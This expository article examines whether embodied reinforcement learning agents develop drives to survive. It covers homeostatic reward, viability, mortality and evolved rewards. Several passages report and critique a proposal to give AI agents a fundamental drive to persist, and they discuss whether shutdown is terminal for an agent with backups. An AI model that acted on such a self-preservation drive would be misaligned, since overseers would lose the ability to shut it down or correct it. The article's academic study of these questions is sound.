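# Drives to survive and keep acting in embodied reinforcement learning agents

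## Rewards, bodily needs and homeostasis

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical signal, the reward. In most of this work, nothing does the agent lasting harm. A simulated agent that "dies" simply restarts, and people power and repair the computers that run it. Some researchers in AI, neuroscience and philosophy want to give artificial agents bodies that can wear out, suffer damage and permanently stop working. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, argued that such a body would give rise to a drive to survive and a drive to keep acting, and that care for others might develop from these drives. They worry that agents that face no bodily risk will cope badly with the physical world and will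 have no way to understand why anyone should care for themselves or others.

Their proposal joins two older subjects, the mathematics of reward and the physiology of bodily regulation.

### A robot that must recharge

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. A learning program, the agent, makes the robot's high-level choices. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. In this example the state is the battery charge, high or low. With a high charge the agent can search for cans, or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. With a low charge it can also go back to base and recharge. Each can gives a reward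 of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and the agent receives a reward of −3.

Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. With illustrative figures in their place, the robot's world looks like this:

| Charge | Action | Outcome | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Stays high (probability 0.8) or falls to low (0.2) | 2 |
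| High | Wait | Stays high | 0.4 |
| Low | Search | Stays low (probability 0.7) | 2 |
| Low | Search | Runs flat; rescue and full charge (0.3) | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Stays low | 0.4 |
| Low | Recharge | Returns to high | 0 |

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is "always search". To compare the two one needs a single figure for a whole future. That figure is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually given less weight:

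$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a can that the robot collects ten steps from now counts for about 0.39 times as much as one it collects on the next step.

The choice of γ changes what the robot should do. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and a robot with a low battery does best to search: the expected reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, against 0.4 for waiting and nothing for recharging. At γ = 0.9 recharging comes out ahead. It leads to an expected return of about 15.3, against 14.7 for searching and 14.1 for waiting, provided the robot acts as well as it can afterwards. The trip to the charger earns nothing in itself. It pays because a full battery makes later searching safe. (A flat battery only interrupts this robot's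 work. A *terminal state*, which an agent cannot leave whatever it does, would end it.)

So far the robot has had an exact measure of its charge, which real machines often lack. A worn gauge might give the same reading for a battery with an hour left as for one with ten minutes. The agent then receives only an *observation*, which may carry less information than the state, and the environment is *partially observable*. Yoshida (2016) explains in *On Reward Function for Survival* that such an agent has to infer the state from its history, the whole sequence of past observations and actions, and that its policy must also use this history.

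Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment even though they are part of its body. The calculation of reward also falls outside the agent, even if it happens on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it.

### Where the reward comes from

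Sutton and Barto chose the reward of −3 for a rescue, and nothing about batteries required that value. If they had chosen 0 and left the rest of the table unchanged, the best policy with a low battery at γ = 0.9 would be to keep searching. Its expected return would be about 16.9, compared with 16.2 for recharging, because a rescue would restore a full charge without a penalty. The robot would repeatedly run its battery flat, even though its body would be just as fragile as before.

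In reinforcement learning, the designer normally decides in advance which events carry a positive reward and which a negative one. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that the standard theory therefore does not explain how rewards arise for a living being. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, write that both theory and algorithms are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", so long as the rewards stay within bounds. They saw this as both a strength and a weakness. The same mathematics can describe an animal that eats because it is hungry and an animal that works for electrical stimulation of its brain, but it leaves unexplained why eating or stimulation is rewarding.

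Singh and colleagues based their own answer on evolution. In animals the reward signal arises inside the body, for example in the dopamine system, and natural selection has shaped what triggers it. To imitate this, they used a computer to search for good reward functions instead of writing one by hand. Their simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point of "fitness" for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The search covered 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based only on hunger also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent neglected food.

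The experiment shows that a reward for one bodily need can arise from selection for something else. It still depends on a designer, because the researchers chose the fitness score, as evolution did for animals in a looser sense.

### Homeostasis

In the 1850s the French physiologist Claude Bernard proposed that complex animals keep their internal environment, including its temperature and blood sugar, stable while conditions outside vary. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses the often-missed point that Bernard considered this stability the precondition of a free and independent life rather than its result. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* in 1926 and gave a full account in *The Wisdom of the Body* in 1932. Homeostasis means keeping internal variables such as energy or temperature within the range the body needs, rather than holding them constant.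 Kuang and Naik (2026), in *How should we teach homeostasis?*, complain that students come away believing that body temperature is fixed at 37 °C, although it fluctuates within limits around that value and the body uses energy to keep it there.

The *set point* is the value to which the system returns. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating according to the difference, which engineers call negative feedback. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) traces this picture to the cyberneticists, the mid-century students of control in machines and animals, rather than to Cannon, whose own conception was broader. Some cyberneticists held in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. Some physiologists now doubt that bodies contain set points at all. Romanovsky, who works on body temperature, argues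 that the brain region once thought to act as the thermostat does not compare the current temperature with a stored target, and that temperature settles at a "balance point" among several independent control loops. An artificial agent does have a set point, because a programmer writes it down as a number, but the doubts about set points in bodies weaken the claim that such an agent works the way an animal does.

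The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that stabilised its own state after a disturbance. He also described survival in terms of *essential variables*, the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to live. These can be drawn as the axes of a graph. In Yoshida's example the axes are energy and water, and the animal is alive as long as its internal state lies inside a region called the *viability zone*, which contains the set point. For the can-collecting robot, the axes might be battery charge and motor temperature. An agent can be far from its set point and still be alive, and this difference between discomfort and death will matter when choosing a reward.

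To stay within the zone, an agent needs *interoception*, the sensing of its own internal state. Yoshida suggests that this sense can be treated as perfect because it operates inside the body, while the agent only partly observes the outside world. This assumption is mathematically convenient, but it would not hold for a robot with a worn battery gauge.

### Drives, and machines that look after themselves

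Homeostasis is something a body must achieve, but the concept does not explain how an animal learns the behaviour that achieves it. In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed drive reduction theory to link homeostasis to learning. In his theory, a need is a deviation of the internal state from its set point, and a drive connects the need to behaviour that will satisfy it. Reinforcement learning researchers later defined drive as a number that grows with distance from the set point, and reward as a decrease in that number.

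Drive reduction does not explain some behaviour, such as exploration and play. Singh and colleagues cite extensive evidence that animals do not engage in these activities merely because they have learned to associate them with food or some other bodily satisfaction. Evolution may well have made exploration rewarding because animals that explored left more offspring, but the individual animal finds exploration rewarding in itself.

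Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small robots that explored a room and recharged themselves at a station. David McFarland and Thomas Bösser later developed simple self-sufficient robots using principles from the study of animal behaviour, and compared natural selection with a market economy. In the 1990s Lola Cañamero built agents with an artificial physiology, a set of internal variables that decay or build up and produce motivations.

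A later paper in this line, *Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013), simulates an agent whose internal variables are nutrition, stamina and restlessness. Nutrition and stamina fall over time unless the agent eats or rests, and the agent can no longer operate if either leaves its permitted range. Restlessness rises over time and also has a set point, but it has no fatal limit. Through reinforcement, the agent learns sequences of behaviour that return it from a random internal state to a satisfactory one. The value of a meal depends on how hungry the agent is.

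George Konidaris and Andrew Barto combined Hull's drives with reinforcement learning in 2006. Their simulated agent needed several nutrients, such as protein, fat and water, and the architecture adjusted the weight of each need to the environment, so the agent was more motivated to seek scarce resources. Ogata and Sugano built a physical robot that monitored its motor temperature and battery level and learned to avoid what harmed its motors or battery. Doya and Uchibe's "Cyber Rodents", also physical robots, recharged from battery packs scattered around their arena.

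Yoshida criticises almost all earlier work on survival for relying on hand-crafted rewards, which did not guarantee that an agent maximising them would survive. With a homeostatic reward, the designer no longer has to assign a value to an event such as a rescue, but still chooses the variables, their set points and their weights.

### Acting before the need arises

The body often adjusts to a demand before it arises. *Stratodynamics* (2026), a paper on layered biological responses, gives two examples: cortisol rises before waking, and the sight or smell of food can start the release of insulin before any sugar has reached the blood. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term *allostasis* in 1988 for this anticipatory regulation. Homeostasis in the narrow sense corrects a deviation after it has occurred, as a thermostat turns on the heat after a room has cooled. In *Predictive regulation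 and human design*, Sterling (2018) attributes prediction to efficiency, because an organism that can foresee its needs wastes less in matching resources to them.

Researchers disagree about whether allostasis needs a separate name. Bechtel and Bich think it doesn't, because Cannon's original idea of homeostasis allows for anticipation, and the circadian biologist Martin Moore-Ede had already used the term "predictive homeostasis" in 1986. The distinction is still useful for describing behaviour. A robot that goes to its charger when its battery level drops is correcting a deviation, while one that tops up a half-full battery because a long corridor lies ahead is acting allostatically. Reinforcement learning can produce allostatic behaviour without changing the set point. As Yoshida and colleagues note, an agent that maximises return weighs future deviations along with the present one, and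 will accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

A designer can therefore build an agent that plans ahead to look after its body. Christov-Moore and colleagues make the stronger claim that two drives can be obtained from the conditions of having a body. The first is to preserve the body, by spending energy on learning and acting so as to stay intact and avoid death. The second is to continue doing so "in as many ways as possible". This second drive is closer to curiosity than to hunger, and belongs with what Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, call intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own history and its model of the world rather than on a particular resource such as food. But the can-collecting robot has a body that can fail, and whether it recharged depended on a number its designers chose. This leaves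 open whether having a body can produce either drive by itself, or whether a person or some process of selection must first make survival matter to the agent.

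## What makes a learning agent embodied and mortal

In a paper published in October 2025 and later revised and retitled, Christov-Moore and colleagues set two conditions for an agent to have a body in the sense relevant to drives. They named both after ideas of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first, *being-in-the-world*, is that the agent is part of its own environment, so events there can change its sensors, its policy and its actuators (the motors and other parts through which it acts). The second, *being-towards-death*, is that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to avoid them.

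Both conditions are much narrower than Heidegger's ideas, but they have the advantage that a programmer can implement them. Heidegger denied that "being-in-the-world" meant being located inside a space, as water is in a glass. He used "being-towards-death" to mean how people relate to their own mortality, not the decay of their bodies.

### An agent inside its environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what it means for an agent to be part of its environment. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter herself. They call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. Their main example of a dualistic agent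 is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that can learn any computable environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, although AIXI's observations affect which actions it takes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents are also dualistic, but only partly. Sutton and Barto place a robot's motors and sensors in the environment, so their framework can represent a worn wheel or a clouded lens as part of the state. But the policy stays outside the environment, and experience changes it only through the learning rule that the programmer wrote. A hard knock or an overheated circuit board does not change it directly. Being-in-the-world requires that the world can also act directly on whatever chooses the agent's actions. Christov-Moore and colleagues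 give the example of hallucinogenic drugs, which change a person's picture of the world by acting on the brain, without supplying any evidence.

The concern predates their paper. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that real agents depend on their environment for resources and that the environment can damage or manipulate them. It also describes work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on agents whose memories the environment can modify. In that setting, an agent that acts partly at random can earn more reward than a predictable one.

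Demski and Garrabrant are mostly interested in problems that go further than this. They ask, for example, how an agent can weigh up an action it already knows it will not take, given that its own decision is just another fact about the world. An agent can satisfy being-in-the-world without solving such problems or reasoning about itself at all, as a simple robot with its control circuits exposed to the rain would.

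### Drifting towards a terminal state

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) compare two mathematical definitions of death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, the environment stops sending the agent percepts. The agent is a rule that turns a history of actions and percepts into the next action, so it cannot act again without a new percept. If the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 0.97, the remaining 0.03 is the probability of death at that step. In the second, the agent falls into a trap where it receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. They proved that an agent that maximises its return behaves identically under both definitions, provided the trap gives a reward of zero.

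The second condition requires drift as well as a terminal state. A vase can break, but if left undisturbed on a shelf, it stays whole without doing anything. The can-collecting robot doesn't drift either, because its charge stays the same while it waits. If its battery does run flat, someone rescues it. A programmer could make the robot mortal by letting its battery drain while it waits and removing the rescuer. The robot would then "die" if it stood still for too long, and recharging would postpone this.

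This suggests a practical test. For a given body and environment, the second condition holds if doing nothing leads to the agent's death and some other policy makes death less likely or delays it.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Christov-Moore and colleagues define *sensitivity* as the degree to which the world can change the agent's own sensors, actuators or policy, and *vulnerability* as the degree to which such changes make a terminal state more likely.

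An agent can be sensitive without being very vulnerable. If a robot needs only its wheels to reach the charger, a jammed gripper changes an actuator but barely affects the robot's chance of survival. Some changes help an agent survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention young children, whose great sensitivity to their surroundings lets them learn and develop in ways that keep them alive as adults. They think an agent that its surroundings can greatly improve can also be ruined by them, and they regard this trade-off as fundamental.

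They also list ways to build sensitivity into a simulation, among them the following:

| Part of the agent | What the programmer adds |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Noise that grows with a running count of damage; readings that go blank; resolution that falls with stored energy |
| Actuators | Motors that deliver a shrinking share of the commanded force; joints that stop responding |
| Policy | Random changes to the network's parameters, in proportion to a "stress" variable; simulated lesions |
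| Memory | Stored entries that fade or vanish at random |
| Computation | Fewer steps of calculation per time step when energy is low or temperature is high |

For example, collisions can wear out a simulated robot's distance sensor. The simulator counts each collision as damage and adds a random error to every reading, with a typical size of, say, 1 cm plus 0.5 cm per collision. After 20 collisions the typical error is 11 cm, so the robot misjudges gaps, hits more walls and damages the sensor further.

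Limits on computation can produce a similar spiral. In most simulations, an agent with 1% of its battery left plans as well as one with a full battery. If planning uses energy and the simulator allows fewer planning steps as energy runs low, a hungry agent will choose worse routes to food and become hungrier. An agent that learns in such a world has a reason to eat early, while it can still plan well.

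In all these cases the computer that runs the policy is unharmed, and "damage" is a rule someone wrote. A simulation therefore can't show that physical bodies have these properties, but it lets researchers switch each kind of sensitivity on or off and compare the results.

### Integrity, and why certainty is the wrong test

*Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given its current sensors, actuators and policy. *Health* is the probability that it keeps its integrity over a stated period. The definition of integrity does not specify how long, or how reliably, the agent must be able to avoid terminal states.

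Control theory has a strict criterion for whether an agent can survive, called the *viability kernel*. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure at all times with probability 1. The kernel can be smaller than the viability zone, which contains every state in which the agent is still alive, because an agent can be alive in a state from which no policy guarantees its survival.

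*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) illustrates this with a hovering spaceship that has five possible states. Gravity grows stronger near the ground, and at each step the ship can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. In state 5 it has crashed. In state 4 it is still in the air, but no sequence of actions can prevent a crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, at least one action lets it avoid crashing indefinitely, so these states form the viability kernel. The paper measures the ship's room for error in each state by counting the actions that keep it viable. State 3 has only one such action, and any other makes a crash unavoidable.

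The kernel differs slightly from integrity because it depends on whether *some* policy would survive, while integrity depends on the agent's actual policy. A ship in state 3 whose policy is to switch off its thrusters is in the kernel but has no integrity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a related reason for judging policies instead of states, with an example in which a safe plan and an unsafe plan take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

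The more serious difficulty is chance. Imagine a body that can be healthy, damaged or dead. At each step, a healthy body becomes damaged with probability 0.1, and a damaged one dies with probability 0.2. In a second version of the example, the agent also repairs damage with probability 0.5 per step:

| Now | Next step, without repair | Next step, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy 0.9, damaged 0.1 | Healthy 0.9, damaged 0.1 |
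| Damaged | Damaged 0.8, dead 0.2 | Healthy 0.5, damaged 0.3, dead 0.2 |
| Dead | Dead 1 | Dead 1 |

Write $h_n$ for the probability that a body that is healthy now will be alive after $n$ steps, and $d_n$ for the same probability when the body is damaged now. Both start at 1 for $n = 0$. To survive $n+1$ steps, a body must survive the first and then a further $n$ from wherever it has landed, so

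$$h_{n+1} = 0.9\,h_n + 0.1\,d_n$$

$$d_{n+1} = 0.8\,d_n \ \text{(no repair)} \qquad d_{n+1} = 0.5\,h_n + 0.3\,d_n \ \text{(repair)}$$

Without repair, the solution for a healthy body is $h_n = 2(0.9^n) - 0.8^n$, which is about 0.59 at ten steps. The other figures come from the same equations:

| Body | Alive after 10 steps | Alive after 100 steps | Average steps until death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no repair | 0.59 | 0.00005 | 15 |
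| Healthy, repair | 0.80 | 0.08 | 40 |
| Damaged, no repair | 0.11 | Practically 0 | 5 |
| Damaged, repair | 0.59 | 0.06 | 30 |

Repair makes a large difference, but death is still certain in the long run in all four cases, because damage keeps coming back and every step spent damaged carries a risk of death. The viability kernel, the set of states from which a body can avoid death for ever, is therefore empty. If integrity meant being in that set, none of these bodies would have any, and the word would not distinguish a sound body with good repair from a broken one with no repair.

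This is not a peculiarity of the example. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, note that over an infinite period the probability of staying safe is zero unless there is some region that the system, once inside, never leaves. Physical machines have no such region, since there is always some chance of an accident. For a fixed number of steps $H$, on the other hand, the probability is informative. In their formulation, adapted to an agent in state $x$ with policy $\pi$, health is

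$$\text{health}_H(x, \pi) = P(\text{alive at every step from } 0 \text{ to } H \mid x, \pi)$$

"Keeping integrity" in the definition of health must then mean that the agent has not yet entered a terminal state, even if it cannot avoid one forever.

Any statement about health must specify the period it covers. Over one step, a healthy body in the example has a health of exactly 1 with or without repair, because it must become damaged before it can die. Over ten steps, the two versions differ by 0.21. A threshold can turn health into a yes-or-no standard. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) takes this approach, counting a state as viable if some policy satisfies the constraints with at least a chosen probability. At a threshold of 0.7 over ten steps, only the healthy body with repair passes.

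We can also measure vulnerability as the drop in health that damage causes. Damage lowers ten-step health from 0.59 to 0.11 without repair, and from 0.80 to 0.59 with it. The world damages both bodies equally often, so they are equally sensitive, but the one that can repair itself is less than half as vulnerable. Such figures are much harder to calculate for a real robot. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that the exact probability is generally infeasible to compute even for simple systems with continuous states, and engineers usually use a guaranteed lower bound instead.

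### Changes that cannot be undone

A change is *irreversible* if no policy can return the agent to the state it left. Death is irreversible, but so are some changes that the agent survives. Once Heim and colleagues' spaceship has sunk to state 3, it can hover there forever but can never climb back to state 1 or 2.

An environment is *ergodic*, in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Many learning algorithms rely on this to explore by trying whatever they have tried least. Their guarantees fail for a helicopter that learns to fly by trial and error, because it cannot recover by itself from a crash. An environment with a terminal state is *non-ergodic*.

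Moldovan and Abbeel required that a helicopter have at least a chosen probability of getting home whenever somebody recalled it. They did not require it to avoid irreversible mistakes with certainty, since some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break it. They proved that deciding whether any policy meets even this weaker requirement is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although this rules out some safe policies.

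"Ergodic" has a second meaning that concerns rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average reward of many agents at one moment equals the average reward of a single agent over an endless life. In its example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where someone may destroy the robot, with a 1% chance on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

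The mistake here is mainly to average over single trips. The safe route's total expected points overtake the direct route's at the 23rd trip, counting zero for every trip after the robot is destroyed. An agent that maximises expected return over a long enough period would therefore choose the safe route too.

In Baumann and colleagues' other example, the expected value really is misleading, even though nobody dies. A gambler starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss of a coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average over all possible gamblers grows by 5% per round. But a win and a loss together multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% per round, and almost all end up with close to nothing. Non-ergodic rewards therefore don't prove that an agent is mortal. Long-run averages don't always reveal mortality either. In the three-state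 example, the average over many bodies and the average over one body's endless future agree in the limit, because every body eventually dies.

### Hard cases

When a video game character falls into a pit and dies, the game restarts. The learning program treats the pit as a terminal state for that round, but the program itself survives and keeps what it learned from the fall. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that standard training setups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, often after a few seconds or minutes of activity. If the agent is the character, it is mortal within a round. But Christov-Moore and colleagues define an agent as a policy together with its sensors and actuators, and nothing in the game threatens the policy.

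The game-playing program can learn that pits are deadly by falling into them, but an agent that dies permanently can't use what it learned. Martin and colleagues proved that as long as AIXI keeps receiving percepts, its estimate of the probability of dying tends to zero along the history it actually experiences, however great the true danger. An agent that can die only once therefore needs another source of knowledge about death, such as early signs of damage or a designer's warning.

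Removing resets does not by itself make an agent mortal. In *You Only Live Once* (2022), the agent has a single long trial to complete a task without human help. It has to cope with the consequences of its mistakes, but the trial ends when it succeeds, and nothing in the set-up requires the agent to decay. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the environment contains irreversible states, such as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach, but the robot can ask a person to reset the scene. Whether a state is terminal thus depends on whether someone is there to help. If a robot falls on its back and cannot right itself, the fall is terminal if it is alone on Mars, but not in a laboratory where someone can set it upright.

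*A robot with a spare body* is harder to kill but still mortal. Suppose its program moves to the spare as soon as the first body dies, and the spare is healthy and has not aged in storage. Only the loss of the second body is then a terminal state. With the figures from the example and no repair, the robot's ten-step health rises from 0.59 to 0.96 and its average life doubles from 15 steps to 30. An unlimited supply of spares would remove the terminal state, though each body would be just as fragile.

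If a program has backups, it is unclear what dies. In 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton distinguished ordinary "immortal" software from *mortal computation*, in which what a system has learned depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is useless on any other. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) turns this distinction into a definition, calling a computation immortal if it can be put together from standard operations that a whole class of machines can perform, as every ordinary computer program can. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes mortal computation as computation in which the knowledge and behaviour cease to exist when the hardware fails.

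Hinton's kind of mortality differs from being-towards-death. A robot on a remote planet may run ordinary software that anyone could copy, but if nobody has copied it, the robot's destruction is final. Conversely, an unusual chip may hold knowledge that nobody can transfer, yet sit in a sealed box where it doesn't have to do anything to survive. Whether destruction or shutdown is a terminal state depends on whether a copy exists and whether someone can and will run it.

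Backups also weaken the claim that any agent that can be improved can also be ruined. An engineer can save a copy of a program, let experience alter the program drastically, and restore the copy if the result is bad. Restoring it loses what the program learned in the meantime. Whether the agent has then survived depends on whether "the agent" means its present policy or the whole line of versions, and the definitions do not settle that.

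A thermostat drifts towards a terminal state, because its sensor and switch can break and it will corrode over the years. But it regulates the temperature of the room, not its own condition. It fails the practical test because its policy has no effect on its health or how long it lasts.

If a thermostat were in an unheated shed where frost would crack its circuits, and it controlled a heater beside them, doing nothing would lead to its destruction and switching on the heater would delay it. If cold also disturbed the circuits that decide when to switch, the thermostat would meet both conditions of embodiment. It would still learn nothing and follow a rule that its maker chose. If the maker had wired the switch backwards, the device would be equally embodied but would freeze.

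## From having a body to having a drive to survive

The thermostat with the miswired heater has a body in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues define, yet nothing in it works to save that body. They nevertheless hold that embodiment leads to a drive to survive. In outline, their argument is:

1. The agent is part of a world that can damage or destroy it.
2. If it does nothing, it drifts towards destruction.
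3. It must therefore act to keep its integrity, its ability to avoid terminal states.
4. It therefore has a homeostatic drive, a motive to stay intact.

The first two lines restate the conditions of embodiment. To support the claim about drift, Christov-Moore and colleagues appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of a closed system never falls. A living body is not closed, because it takes in energy and gives off heat. It can stay in order as long as it gets enough energy and uses some of it for repairs, so staying intact takes action. But the law doesn't specify how fast disorder grows, and some things stay intact without doing any work. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an artefact can exist without doing anything,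 while an organism exists only through what it does.

The last step is the difficult one. Christov-Moore and colleagues write that "the fundamental drive for an embodied agent is to persist in its being". They reason that such an agent, under constant threat of death, must act to minimize the chance of losing its integrity. This argument explains how a general urge to persist becomes a specific concern with energy, temperature or damage, but it takes the urge itself as a premise and so doesn't explain where it comes from. They cite a seventeenth-century philosopher and two twentieth-century biologists in support.

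### Conatus and autopoiesis

Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that each thing, as far as it can, strives to persevere in its own being. He called this striving *conatus* and considered it the thing's essence. He also thought that only something outside a thing could destroy it.

Spinoza attributed conatus to everything, including stones, so on his account having it is not enough to make something seek out a charger. His view that destruction comes from outside also fits poorly with the idea of drift, since batteries and joints wear out through their own normal operation. He reserved the word "desire" for striving accompanied by awareness of it, so he too distinguished striving from wanting.

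*Autopoiesis*, or self-production, is a narrower idea. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in the early 1970s to define what makes a system alive. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and those components keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, the metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs. The cell thus keeps its own organisation steady, unlike a thermostat, which regulates the temperature of a room.

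This gives conatus a mechanism and restricts it to living things. But Maturana and Varela at first denied that it gave organisms any purpose, which they regarded as something an observer adds to the description. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that a self-producing system has a purpose of its own, which is to continue existing.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production alone doesn't allow a system to treat a worsening situation differently from an improving one, because the system either keeps its organisation or loses it. He therefore added *adaptivity*, the capacity to distinguish tendencies that lead towards the limit of viability from those that lead away from it, and to act to turn the first into the second. A cell that only withstands a falling sugar supply is autopoietic until it dies, while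 one that swims towards sugar when the supply starts to fall is also adaptive. So even for organisms, Di Paolo needed a further premise to get from self-maintenance to anything like motivation.

### What "must act" means

In the third step of the argument, "must" means that the agent has to act *if* it is to survive. It doesn't follow that the agent has a drive to survive, just as a car that needs oil changes to keep running has no motive to get them.

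In reinforcement learning, we can state precisely how having a body differs from having a drive to survive. Suppose a robot next to its charger has a full battery that lasts three steps. At each step it either plugs in, which refills the battery, or idles, which uses a third of a full charge. It dies after three idle steps in a row. If the reward is always zero, even for death, every policy has a return of zero, so plugging in is no better than idling, and no amount of experience will change that. A robot that chooses between the two with equal odds will last 14 steps on average. If we keep the body and the danger the same but give the robot a reward of 1 for each step it is alive, the best policy is always to plug in before the battery runs out.

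Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that death makes things matter, because a limited life gives an agent a reason to act now rather than later. The unrewarded robot has a very limited life but no reason to act now, because a deadline creates urgency only if something of value depends on meeting it.

The argument does hold in a weaker form, in which mortality affects only which robots remain. If 500 robots choose at random and 500 are programmed always to plug in, then after 100 steps all of the robots that plug in will be running, and probably none of the random ones. Death will have removed the robots that behaved differently without changing any robot's program, though someone who saw only the survivors might think that mortality had given them a drive to survive.

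A designer can give an embodied agent a drive to survive by writing a reward that depends on the state of its body, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Selection can also produce this drive if the agents that survive make copies of themselves that vary a little. Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on selection when they cite biological evolution as evidence that embodied agents come to extend their control over the world, and propose that simulated evolution might have the same effect. But selection requires variation and inheritance as well as mortality, and having a body doesn't guarantee either of them.

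### Rewards that evolve

Singh and colleagues gave the idea of a selected reward a precise form. For an agent $A$ and a set of reward functions $R_A$, the optimal reward function is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random from those the agent might face, $h$ is the history of the agent's whole life as it learns in $E$ with reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The agent learns from $r$ alone and never receives $F$, and the best $r$ may be quite unlike $F$. In their experiment with food and water, where only meals counted towards fitness, the best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Fitness was highest when these two rewards differed by exactly 0.04.

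Their other experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Two boxes held food when closed, and an agent had to open one and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for a closed one (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes before any food appeared, and began eating as soon as it did.

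These experiments show that selection can favour rewards for things that help only much later. They are weaker evidence about survival because the computer found the rewards by trying every candidate, every agent lived for a fixed time, and no agent could starve.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let their simulated agents die. The agents are discs that move around a walled area and eat by touching food. A meal adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive costs 0.001 units per step and moving costs extra, so even a motionless agent needs a meal every 1,000 steps. The chance of dying rises as energy falls and as the agent ages, and the chance of having a child rises with energy. Nobody ranks the agents or picks the parents. The reward at each step is

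$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items eaten and $|a_t|$ is the strength of the agent's movement. A child inherits the two weights $w$ with small random changes, along with 40% of its parent's energy. It doesn't inherit anything its parent learned. Each newborn starts with an untrained neural network and has to learn how to behave from its inherited reward.

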